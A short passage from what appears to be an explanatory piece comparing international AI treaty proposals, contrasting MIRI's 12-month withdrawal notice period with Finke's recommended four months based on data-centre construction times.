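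The proposals differ on how quickly a state may leave the agreement. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members may act to ensure that the departing state cannot build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months, because members may need to respond quickly if a country outside the agreement starts building a large data centre, and the fastest construction so far took about four months. A short notice period would do little harm if the penalty for an earlier run stayed in force after the violator left.
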